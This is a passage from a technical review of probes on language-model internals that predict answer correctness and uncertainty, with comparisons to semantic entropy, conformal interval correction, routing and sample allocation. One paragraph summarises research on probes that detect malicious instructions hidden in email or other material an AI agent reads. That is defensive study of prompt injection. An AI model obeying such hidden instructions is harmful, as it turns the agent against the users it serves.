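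With about 800 training answers, though, chance alone should rarely reverse a signal as strong as 0.70. The training procedure may have contributed. It stops after 20 rounds without improvement in validation AUROC, and a one-input probe's AUROC cannot improve until its weight changes sign. At the study's settings, a weight can move by roughly 0.5 in 20 rounds, so one that should be positive but randomly starts at −0.7 could still be negative when training stops. This is a conjecture based on the published settings, and starting the weight at zero would easily test it.

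The simplest remedy is to fix the sign in advance when there is good reason to expect it. For example, high token entropy should go with wrong answers. As the only input to a trained probe, token entropy had an average AUROC of 0.39 on other datasets of the same task and 0.42 on other tasks. It did far better without training in the study's test on long texts.

### Larger probes and more labels

The study also tried a network with one hidden layer of 32 units and a small convolutional network. These helped with some weak signals but did not consistently improve transfer. In one test, the researchers trained probes on the last hidden state of Qwen3-8B, using 128 claims from biographies the model had written. They tested the probes on other claims from the same set and on texts about eight other topics or sets of people. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.724 on the source biographies and 0.608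 on the new texts, while the 32-unit network had 0.737 and 0.572. That network has about 131,000 weights for 128 examples, so it can easily fit details that occur only in the source.

For many signals, 128 to 256 labelled examples were enough to reach a satisfactory AUROC on familiar data. The same biography test shows how little this says about transfer:

| Labelled claims | Source biographies | New texts | Gap |
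|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.648 | 0.581 | 0.067 |
| 128 | 0.724 | 0.608 | 0.116 |
| 256 | 0.782 | 0.620 | 0.162 |

More labels from the same source mostly improve a probe's performance on that source. Going from 64 to 256 labels raised AUROC by 13 points on the source and by 4 points on the new texts.

### Labels and prompts

Srey and colleagues had a person grade 100 answers from each of three datasets to check labels based on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The ROUGE-L labels matched the person's grades on 85% of the TriviaQA answers but only 55% of the SciQ answers. Labels from a language model judge matched on 98% and 94%, respectively.

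This rough calculation of how much such errors could matter is not from the study. Suppose the two classes are equally large and a random share e of the labels is wrong. A share e of the examples in each labelled class then belongs to the other class, so the difference between the classes' average hidden states shrinks to 1 − 2e times its true size. The sampling noise in those averages stays about the same, so measuring the smaller difference equally well takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples. This is 1.3 times as many if 6% of the labels are wrong, and 100 times if 45% are.

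Labeling errors in practice are systematic, which can do more harm than random errors. Scoring answers by word overlap tends to mark correct answers wrong when their wording is unusual. A probe trained on those labels may learn to predict the wording, and adding more labels of the same kind would not correct this.

Raw agreement can also make a poor judge look good. The study therefore reports Cohen's kappa,

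κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the short answers well, but it labelled every claim in a sample about books as true. If nine in ten of those claims are right, its labels would match a careful person's 90% of the time. Chance agreement would also be 90%, so κ would be 0. The researchers switched to GPT-5.4-Mini for the long texts.

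The researchers also compared instructions that asked the answering model for a direct answer, one sentence of reasoning, or step-by-step reasoning. Probe performance changed with the instructions on ARC, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, and they chose direct answers for their pre-trained probes. On MATH-500, however, reasoning could substantially improve both the model's accuracy and the probes, especially for Gemma.

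Reasoning sometimes does harm, perhaps because many signals are averages over all generated tokens, and most tokens in a long explanation have little to do with whether the final answer is right. In tests of this idea, reading only the answer's tokens helped some probes on hidden states but severely hurt several that use token probabilities. It is probably safest to train a probe on answers in the format it will be used on.

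### Pre-trained probes on long texts

For their test without target labels, Srey and colleagues trained linear probes on about 7,000 answers pooled from the seven datasets. They then asked three language models to write about people, artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks and films. Another model split each text into single factual claims, which gave about 500 to 1,000 claims for each topic and language model, and GPT-5.4-Mini labelled them. The probes had not been trained on these topics in this form or on any long text.

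The main comparisons were probes trained on 256 claims from a separate set of biographies, semantic entropy from five samples per query, and untrained scores computed from token probabilities. The table shows the mean AUROC over the eight test sets, with standard errors of about 0.01.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, last hidden state | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
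| Pre-trained, lookback ratio | 0.614 | 0.486 | 0.622 |
| Pre-trained, top probabilities by layer | 0.687 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| Pre-trained, internal variance | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Pre-trained, average of the last three | 0.673 | 0.615 | 0.660 |
| Biography-trained, last hidden state | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Biography-trained, internal variance | 0.641 | 0.584 | 0.661 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
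| Token entropy, untrained | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |

The average of three pre-trained probes is half a point ahead of semantic entropy for Qwen, one point behind for Gemma and nearly three points ahead for Llama. So a probe with no labels from the new topics can, on average, match semantic entropy computed from five samples. Choosing the best probe for each model would look a little better, but a user without labels could not make that choice.

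Results differ widely between topics, which the averages don't show. For Qwen, the probe on top probabilities by layer scores 0.801 on films, compared with 0.701 for semantic entropy, but only 0.693 on landmarks, compared with 0.728. For Gemma, the same probe scores four points higher than semantic entropy on inventions and almost ten points lower on films. On events, no method in the study exceeds 0.63 for any of the three models.

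Some pre-trained probes perform at or near chance. The lookback probe for Gemma scores between 0.439 and 0.503 on the eight sets. The probe on the last hidden state scores 0.509 on events for Qwen and 0.467 on artworks for Llama. Some of these figures are imprecise because wrong claims are rare. For example, only about 29 of Gemma's 637 claims about books were wrong, and the standard errors for that set are around five points.

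Untrained token entropy, in the last row of the table, also needs just one answer and scores within about one point of the best pre-trained probe for every model. Internal variance uses token entropy as one of its three inputs, but its average is never higher than that of token entropy alone. Most of the best probes' performance on this task may therefore come from token entropy, which any provider of token probabilities already supplies.

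Training on labels from the target data helped for two of the three models. On the source biographies, the best probe trained on biographies scored 0.782 for Qwen and 0.756 for Gemma, compared with 0.738 and 0.711 for the best pre-trained probes. For Llama, the two scored almost the same, at 0.774 and 0.775.

The comparison on new topics may be somewhat unfair to the biography-trained probes. The judge had reference evidence for the source biographies but not for the other texts. It labelled 33% of Qwen's claims as right in the source biographies and 67% in the new biographies, although the prompts were nearly the same. The biography-trained probes may have learned a stricter standard than the one used to test them. The judge also changed between training and testing for the pre-trained probes, so it isn't clear how much the difference in labels favoured them.

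Probes on a second model that only reads the text, the workaround for closed models described earlier, sometimes did slightly better than probes on the model that wrote it. When a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, processed claims written by Qwen3-8B, the average of three pre-trained probes on the smaller model reached 0.694, compared with 0.673 for probes on Qwen3-8B itself. For claims written by Gemma, probes on Qwen3-4B reached 0.629, compared with 0.615 for probes on Gemma. When Gemma processed Qwen3-8B's claims, the probes reached only 0.623. These results suggest that even probes on the model that wrote the claims may mostly estimate how plausible a claim is.

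### Probes trained on long texts

Training a probe on long texts avoids the change of format. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, built pre-trained probes, which they call uncertainty heads, for several open models. Each head is a small transformer with about 10 million parameters. It uses the attention weights on the few tokens just before each token, and the largest token probabilities, to estimate whether a given claim is unsupported.

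For the largest training set, the researchers had each language model answer 3,300 requests for biographies, then used GPT-4o to split the texts into claims and label each claim. This cost about $100 per language model. They tested the heads on biographies and on seven other topics, similar to those Srey and colleagues later used.

The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold is lowered to catch more of the wrong claims. Random guessing scores about the share of claims that are wrong, so the baseline differs by topic. For Mistral 7B, the head scored 0.66 on biographies, compared with 0.50 for the best untrained score and 0.29 for random guessing. Averaged over the other seven topics, the figures were 0.44, 0.28 and 0.15. The values are lower on new topics at least partly because a smaller share of the claims are wrong.

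A head for Gemma 2 9B, trained only on English biographies, also worked on biographies in other languages. It scored 0.58 in Russian, 0.54 in Chinese and 0.44 in German, 9 to 13 points above the best untrained score in each language. The Russian score is higher than the English one (0.46), but more of the Russian claims were wrong.

Shelmanov and colleagues found that adding hidden states made the heads worse even on familiar topics. On validation biographies, a head with attention and token probabilities scored 64.2, but one that also had hidden states scored 58.9, and one with only hidden states scored 58.2. Heads that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while those that used attention might not overfit even after ten. This seems to contradict the strong results for hidden states in the seven question datasets, but the difference may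 be due to the probe, because a transformer with millions of weights can memorise details of the hidden states that a linear probe cannot.

It may also explain why a large probe worked well here but not in the test with 128 claims. The heads were trained on labelled claims from thousands of texts, and did not use the signal most likely to contain details of the subject.

The study does not include repeated sampling among its main comparisons, so it doesn't show how many samples a head could replace. A head adds about 5% to generation time, far less than an extra sample would.

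*Simple factuality probes detect hallucinations in long-form natural language generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) used much simpler probes on final hidden states. Srey and colleagues report that these probes also worked on texts about other people or things and on texts by other models. Like the uncertainty heads, these probes were both trained and tested on long texts, so the change in data is smaller than for a probe trained on short quiz answers.

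Training probes on labelled long texts can help a great deal. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, probes trained this way reached the AUROC of 0.90 mentioned earlier. Asking the models whether parts of their long texts were made up gave only 0.58 to 0.68, about the range of the pre-trained probes on new topics, though the datasets and labels differ.

### How varied the training data should be

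Shelmanov and colleagues added six more topics to the biographies in the training data and tested each head on the topic left out of its training. The average score rose by less than 0.01. Training on biographies alone apparently worked almost as well for other topics, such as books and cities.

Whether variety helps depends on how far one kind of data stands in for another. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* measured this for probes that monitor conversations for high-stakes situations, harmful replies or failures to follow instructions. The study fitted each learning curve with

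A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)),

where n is the number of training samples, L is the starting AUROC, U is the level that the curve approaches and k sets its steepness. At n = m, half of the gain is in hand, so m is the half-gain size. With L = 0.5, U = 0.9, m = 22 and k = 1, the AUROC is 0.70 after 22 samples and 0.82 after 88.

The median half-gain size was 22 samples for the high-stakes and harmful probes and 164 for the instruction probes. The instruction figure was higher because those probes transferred less well between kinds of conversation. A probe trained on one kind scored 0.98 on the other kinds for high-stakes data, 0.86 for harmful replies, and 0.80 for instruction data. When probes were trained only on the kind of conversation used in the test, the half-gain size was about 7 to 11 samples for all three concepts, so following instructions is not a harder concept to learn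 from suitable examples.

The study turns this into a rule for planning. Suppose a concept covers K kinds of data, and a probe trained on one kind has an average AUROC of T on the others. The mixture then needs about

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many samples as a single kind. If T is 1, any kind will do and R is 1. If T is 0.5, the kinds have nothing in common and R equals K. For the instruction data, with six kinds and T = 0.80, the rule gives 3, while the measured value was about 5. On real conversations it gives 5.1 and the measurement was 4.7. It was within a factor of two for 12 of the 14 real test sets and 8 of 13 generated ones, so it can help set a budget but not an exact number.

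Nobody has tested the rule on probes of a model's uncertainty. As a rough illustration, the averaged hidden states had an AUROC of 0.64 across three question tasks, for which the rule gives 2.4, close to the maximum of 3. Someone training on hidden states should therefore plan to collect labels for each task almost separately.

More training samples do not help if they don't resemble the data the probe will be used on. With 590 synthetic samples each, instruction probes averaged 0.71 when the model generating the samples was given only the concept, and 0.84 when it was also given a description of the kinds of conversation in the test. A general description of the intended use can thus help more than additional data, even when no labelled examples from that use exist.

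Larger training sets can sometimes narrow the gap between a probe's performance on its training data and on new data. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. As the training set grew, AUROC improved on attacks, tasks and agent instructions that were all new to the probe, reaching 0.909 with 256 samples.

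In the biography test, the gap widened with more labels, but that test measures a different gap. Dong and colleagues compare scores on new data with scores on the training examples themselves, which a probe can fit almost perfectly when there are few of them. Some of the narrowing they found is therefore due to reduced overfitting. In the biography test, both scores come from claims outside the training set, so the gap measures only what the probe loses when the texts change.

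### Buying a probe off the shelf

Someone looking for doubtful factual claims can expect a useful but weak ranking from a probe without collecting any labels. Suppose 150 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and the probe's scores for right and wrong claims follow normal distributions with equal spread. At an AUROC of 0.68, checking the 100 most suspicious claims would find about 34 wrong ones and miss the other 116, while checking 100 claims at random would find about 15. Probes trained on labelled long texts reach an AUROC of 0.90, at which the same number of checks would find about 73.

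The buyer also avoids the upfront labelling. By the earlier break-even formula, using the probe recovers the cost of generating 7,000 single answers after 1,400 queries that would otherwise take five samples each, not counting the cost of grading. All users of the probe can share the upfront cost.

The probabilities from such a probe are much less reliable than its rankings, because calibration was poor even on familiar data. As with other correctness probes, users need to check some answers on the target data to set a threshold.

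A probe that works on a new topic will not necessarily work on a different kind of task. Most of the encouraging results concern factual claims about well-known people, places and things. Srey and colleagues did not test open conversation or exchanges with several turns. None of these probes estimates the mean, spread or percentiles of a model's answers, so someone who wants the predictive distribution would still need a probe trained for that purpose.

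Before paying for a probe, a buyer should ask how it compares with token entropy, which needs no training, on a topic left out of the probe's training and for the same language model. A high AUROC on data like the probe's training data is not enough, because a lookback probe would also have passed that test but did no better than guessing on Gemma's long texts.

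## What still needs samples, and how to combine them with a probe

A probe returns a probability or a few percentiles but no answers, so it can't replace every use of sampling. Sampling is also the best way to check a pre-trained probe on new data, and it can be used for queries on which the probe is uncertain.

### Tasks that need the text

Majority voting draws several answers to a question and returns the most common one. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared a vote among five answers with a single greedy answer on three maths datasets. Voting raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 58.3% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 80.9% to 82.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A correctness probe can predict whether the vote will succeed, but it doesn't supply the winning answer. If the question has a short, fixed list of options, however, a probe can predict the choice directly,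 as Boppana and colleagues' probe did.

Another method generates N answers and uses unit tests or a second model to pick the best. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being right, ten answers include at least one right answer with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%. A probe can't replace these samples, because even a perfect estimate of the 20% doesn't provide any answers to pick from.

Separate probe forecasts for several future steps don't show how those steps vary together. Suppose a probe gives the same 90% interval, 84 to 116, for a shop's sales on each of the next two days, and both distributions are normal with a mean of 100. If the two days are independent, the 90% interval for total sales is 177 to 223. If they always rise and fall together, it is 168 to 232, and if a good day always exactly makes up for a bad one, the total is always 200. The separate intervals fit all three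 cases, but sampled two-day forecasts distinguish them because each sample contains both days. A probe could learn to predict the total directly, but other questions, such as how likely both days are to exceed 110, would need further probes.

### Errors that sampling misses

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 answers sampled at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as the greedy one. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

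The researchers then tested how well several methods separate each kind of error from correct answers. The AUROCs in the table are averages over four models and two datasets, calculated from the study's results.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probabilities | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Correctness probe, same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
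| Correctness probe, other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Semantic entropy cannot detect self-consistent errors, because they are defined as errors whose samples all agree. Its AUROC on these errors can fall below 0.5, since the model's samples disagree on some questions it answers correctly. How much this matters in practice depends on the share of a model's errors that are self-consistent, which grows as other errors become rarer.

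A probe trained on sampled entropy tends to miss self-consistent errors, as sampling does, while a correctness probe can learn from them because they are labelled wrong. But the table may somewhat overstate how well correctness probes perform, because Tan and colleagues trained each probe on data in which all the wrong answers were of the kind it was tested on. A probe trained on an ordinary mixture would see fewer self-consistent errors.

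Different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently makes the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B makes a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read each question and answer, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 on the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 on the other. Reading an answer is much faster than writing new ones, but a 70B model performs about ten times as many operations per token as a 7B one, so a large second model can take as much computation as several samples.

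### Testing a pre-trained probe on new data

Someone who wants to use a numerical probe on a new dataset can test it with few samples. They draw one forecast from the language model for each of m target prompts and count how many fall inside the probe's 90% intervals. If the true coverage is 90% and the prompts are independent, the standard error of the observed share is

√(0.9 · 0.1 / m),

which is 4.2 percentage points for m = 50 and 2.1 points for m = 200.

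Suppose the user treats measured coverage more than two standard errors below 90% as a warning. A warning then requires at least 10 forecasts outside the intervals with 50 prompts, or at least 29 with 200 prompts. The table shows the chance of a warning for several true coverages, three of them close to those that Piskorz and colleagues measured on real series.

| True coverage | 50 prompts | 200 prompts |
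|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 3% |
| 88% | 7% | 16% |
| 82% | 40% | 91% |
| 68% | 98% | nearly 100% |

Fifty samples are therefore enough to detect a drop in coverage to 68%, but even 200 would usually miss a drop to 88%. Detecting the smaller drop four times out of five would take about 1,900 prompts. Most users don't need to detect it, since a 90% interval with 88% coverage is rarely a serious problem.

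Drawing more samples from the same prompts helps much less than adding prompts. If an interval is in the wrong place, nearly all the samples for that prompt will miss it together. With k samples for each prompt, the variance of the observed coverage is

0.09 · [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / (mk),

where ρ is the correlation between hits and misses on the same prompt. Suppose half the intervals cover every sample and the other half cover 80%. Then ρ is 0.11, and 20 samples for each of 50 prompts are worth about 320 independent ones, not 1,000. If 90% of the intervals cover everything and the rest cover nothing, ρ is 1 and the 1,000 samples are worth only 50. Prompts can also depend on one another, for example if they are overlapping pieces of the same series, so a test should draw them from as many different series as possible.

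Probes that rank answers need a different test. For an entropy probe, the user could sample ten answers to each of 50 target questions, label each question's entropy high or low, and compute the probe's AUROC. If the AUROC is 0.75 and half the questions have high entropy, the standard error is about 0.07 with 50 questions and about 0.03 with 200. Fifty questions are therefore enough to distinguish a good probe from a useless one, but not an AUROC of 0.75 from one of 0.70.

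### Correcting the intervals

If coverage is too low in the test, a second set of samples can often correct it without retraining the probe. The simplest form of split conformal prediction starts from a single prediction ŷ for each prompt. It computes the errors |y − ŷ| on a separate calibration set, takes roughly their 90th percentile Q, and uses ŷ − Q to ŷ + Q as the interval, so all the intervals have the same width.

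Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, adapted the method to predicted percentiles, so the intervals can be wider for some inputs than for others. With a probe used in place of sampling, it works as follows.

1. Choose n target prompts at random, and draw one forecast y from the language model for each.

2. Compute the probe's lower and upper percentiles, q_lo and q_hi, for each prompt, and the score E = max(q_lo − y, y − q_hi). The score is positive if y lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside.

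3. For a target coverage of 1 − α, sort the scores and let Q be the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.

4. For every new prompt, use the interval from q_lo − Q to q_hi + Q.

If the interval is 300 to 420, a forecast of 435 has a score of 15 and a forecast of 350 has −50. With 50 prompts and a target of 90%, k is 46. If Q, the 46th smallest score, is 25, the corrected interval is 275 to 445. If Q is negative, the original intervals were too wide and the method narrows them.

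However bad the probe is, the corrected intervals have coverage of at least 1 − α if the calibration prompts and the new prompt are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 scores, so it is at most Q with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is 46/51 = 90.2% in the example. Romano and colleagues also prove that coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if no two scores are equal, so with 50 calibration prompts it is between 90% and 92%.

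This guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the user might have drawn. Coverage on future prompts varies between sets, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points for sets of 50 prompts and about two for sets of 200. The correction still needs only one sample per calibration prompt, compared with the 1.8 million samples behind the smallest training set of Piskorz and colleagues.

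Exchangeability fails if the calibration prompts come from the source data and the new prompts from the target data, or if the prompts change after calibration. Someone who calibrates in January and still uses the correction in June should draw a new set of prompts. The calibration prompts also can't be used to check the corrected intervals, because the correction is chosen so that 46 of the 50 forecasts lie inside them.

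For numerical probes, adding the same Q to every interval makes little sense if some series have values in thousandths and others in billions. The user can instead divide each score by the width of the probe's interval, then multiply Q by the width of the interval for each new prompt. The guarantee still holds because the proof uses only the ranks of the scores.

The method corrects coverage but doesn't add information about which forecasts are uncertain. Suppose a probe centres all its intervals correctly but can't distinguish series whose forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 from equally common series with a standard deviation of 100. To reach 90% coverage overall, every interval must extend about 128 on each side. The first group needs only 16 for 90% coverage, and the second is still covered only 80% of the time. On simulated data, Romano and colleagues' method produced intervals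 with an average length of 1.99, compared with 2.91 for the fixed-width method, with about 91% coverage for both. That advantage depends on predicted percentiles that follow the real spread. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, found that Romano and colleagues' method typically gives tighter intervals than a competing way of combining conformal prediction with quantile regression.

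Series outside the probe's range can make the correction useless. If a quarter of the target series have forecasts far above the largest number the probe can predict, about 12 of the 50 scores will be very large, and so will Q. The intervals would then reach 90% coverage by being extremely wide for every series. It's better to remove the out-of-range series first and forecast them by sampling.

This kind of conformal correction also leaves the ranking of correctness scores unchanged, so a probe that separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance has to be retrained, because recalibrating it won't help.

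### Sampling only the uncertain queries

A user doesn't have to choose between the probe and sampling for a whole dataset. They can run the probe on every query and draw N samples only for those it finds uncertain. If that is a fraction f of the queries, the expected cost per query is

p + fNs,

in the earlier notation, where p is the cost of running the probe and s the cost of one sample. Sampling everything costs Ns, so the combination saves (1 − f)Ns − p.

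Suppose N is 10, running the probe takes a hundredth of the compute of one sample, and the probe sends 30% of queries to sampling. Each query then takes the compute of 3.01 samples on average, instead of 10. Training the probe on 256 prompts with ten samples each uses 2,560 samples, which the savings make up for after 2,560 / 6.99, or about 366 queries. Replacing sampling entirely would make up for them after about 256 queries, but the uncertain queries would no longer get the full accuracy of ten samples.

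This works only if the probe assigns high uncertainty to the questions the model is likely to get wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. On familiar data, the 300 questions the probe ranks as most uncertain include 150 of the wrong answers, and sampling detects 100 of those. If the probe's ranking is no better than chance on new data, the 300 questions include only 60 wrong answers, and sampling detects 40. Both cases take 3,000 samples, so the failure can't be detected from the number of samples used.

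With a fixed threshold, the result can be even more misleading. If the new prompts shift all the scores toward "certain", the probe may send only 2% of the questions to sampling. The number of samples falls to 200, which looks like an improvement, but at least 180 of the 200 wrong answers go unchecked.

One safeguard is to draw repeated samples for a random 5% of the questions that the probe scores as certain. In the example with 300 uncertain questions, this adds 35 questions and 350 samples, which is about 12% more sampling. If the answers to these questions disagree about as often as the answers to the uncertain ones, the probe is no longer useful. This check can't detect errors that the model makes consistently across samples. Finding those requires graded answers or a second model.

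Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes in a related way, to decide which language model should answer each question. For every model i in a pool, a probe reads the prompt and estimates the probability of success pᵢ. The system chooses the model with the highest value of

pᵢ − λcᵢ,

where cᵢ is the model's average cost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. If a cheap model has p = 0.7 and c = 0.1, and an expensive one has p = 0.9 and c = 1, the system chooses the expensive model at λ = 0.1 (0.80 against 0.69) and the cheap one at λ = 0.3 (0.67 against 0.60).

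On MATH, this method matched the 92% accuracy of the best model, GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning effort, at about 70% lower cost. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, it matched the same model's 93.3% for $1.15 instead of $1.75. On GSM8K, it chose a 7B model that was as accurate as the most expensive option at about a seventh of the price. The probes saved money by avoiding expensive samples, but the chosen model still generated five answers and took a vote.

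These savings depend on probes, which work less well when models reason at length. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. Each probe also needs hidden states from its own model, so every model in the pool has to read every prompt. The study did not test whether a probe trained on maths could be used to choose between models for programming tasks.

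### Speculative decoding with a probe

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small draft model write the next few tokens. The large target model then checks all of them in one parallel pass, keeps those it accepts and replaces the first one it rejects. The standard acceptance rule is designed to give the final text exactly the same distribution as if the target model had written it alone. However, it rejects a draft that has the right meaning but different wording.

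In *Beyond Tokens*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) check a whole step of reasoning at a time. They want to know how likely each model is to write a step that means the same as the draft. Estimating this by sampling would take many continuations for every step and slow generation, so they use probes. To train the probes, they generated 20 responses per example and grouped them by meaning, as for semantic entropy. If 8 of the 20 share a meaning, each of those 8 gets the label 0.4.

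One probe predicts this probability for the target model (P) and another for the draft model (R). The system accepts a step with probability min(1, P/R), so a step with P = 0.4 and R = 0.5 has an 80% chance of being accepted. If the system rejects the step, the target model generates a new one.

With a 1.5B draft model, the system was on average 2.7 times as fast as DeepSeek-R1-32B alone and 2.1 times as fast as QwQ-32B alone. Average accuracy fell by 4.9% and 3.9%, respectively, so the method changes the results. Even perfect probes would not prevent such changes. If the draft model always proposes meaning A, while the target model would choose A or B with equal probability, the system accepts A half the time. After a rejection, the target model writes A half the time, so A appears in 75% of cases instead of 50%. Standard speculative decoding avoids this by sampling the replacement from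 a corrected distribution.

The probes transferred well between maths and science. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 89.2% with probes trained on maths, 87.5% with probes trained on science and 77.5% with random numbers in place of the probes. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy was 57.3% with probes trained on science, 55.2% with probes trained on maths and 30.8% with random numbers. Both training sets came from the same collection of written-out reasoning, which may have made the transfer easier.

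Accuracy on AMC23 depended on grouping the training responses correctly by meaning. When Dong and colleagues moved a random 10% of the responses to wrong groups, accuracy fell to 86.6%. With 30%, it fell to 71.7%, lower than with random numbers. Collecting the training data for both models took about ten hours on a server with two GPUs, grouping took another two hours, and training took 20 minutes. In long reasoning, a probe can make up this time fairly quickly because it saves time at many steps of every answer.

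### Giving some questions more samples than others

When a test can recognise a right answer, extra samples are worth more on some questions than on others. If one sample succeeds with probability μ, the chance of at least one success in b samples is 1 − (1 − μ)^b. One more sample adds

μ(1 − μ)^b.

Suppose three questions have success probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, and we have 12 samples to divide among them. Giving each question four samples solves 1.32 questions on average. If each sample instead goes to the question with the largest expected gain, the questions get four, eight and zero samples, and an average of 1.51 are solved. More samples would add little on the easy question after its first four, or on the nearly impossible one at any point. After b samples, the expected gain from another is largest for a question with success probability μ = 1/(b + 1), so questions of intermediate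 difficulty should get the most samples.

Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, trained models to predict these gains before any sampling. Using the predictions to allocate samples on maths, at moderate and high budgets, they matched the success rate of equal allocation with 25% to 50% fewer samples. On a full set of chat queries, they needed 0% to 10% fewer samples for the same quality. But for maths, the predictor was a fine-tuned copy of the language model, not a probe on its unchanged hidden states.

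For programming, Damani and colleagues used a small probe, which helped when the budget was below eight samples per question but did worse at high budgets than giving every question the same number. The model could not solve about half the problems, and small prediction errors led the method to give many samples to them. If the probe predicts a 1% success rate for an impossible problem, the next sample appears to add 0.01 to the chance of solving it. For a problem with a 30% success rate that has already had ten samples, another adds only 0.3 · 0.7¹⁰ = 0.008, so the impossible problem gets the sample. Sorting questions into a few groups by predicted difficulty, and giving every question in a group the same number of samples, avoided the loss.

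*Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) takes a similar approach. It reuses a difficulty predictor from model training to sort prompts into three groups, and draws fewer samples for those that look easy or unsolvable. Other successors need no predictor trained in advance. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) estimates difficulty from the samples as they arrive, and *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) repeatedly uses earlier responses to decide which questions should get more samples.

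*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) examines how accurate a predictor must be. Bae divided a budget of 16 attempts per problem among maths problems that a small model, Pythia-1.4B, rarely solves. Trying the unsolved problems in turn solved 14% of the set, while using a related model's past success on the same problems to choose which to try next solved about 27%.

Bae then added noise to this information. The gain was about 12 percentage points when the predicted and actual success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, but only 4 points at 0.67 and 2 points at 0.50. It disappeared between 0.3 and 0.4, and below that the predictions made the results worse. The gain also nearly vanished when the test accepted 5% of wrong answers, because the system then stopped working on problems it hadn't solved.

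Bae's predictors used past runs or the text of the problem, not hidden states. The probes of Lugoloobi and colleagues had rank correlations with success rates of 0.64 for two Qwen maths models, and for GPT-OSS-20B the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as reasoning effort increased. Their problems and models differed from Bae's, but the figures suggest that a probe may be barely accurate enough even on familiar data. Before using a probe to divide samples on a new dataset, it makes sense to measure its rank correlation on a few hundred target questions, and to sample all unsolved questions equally if the correlation is low.
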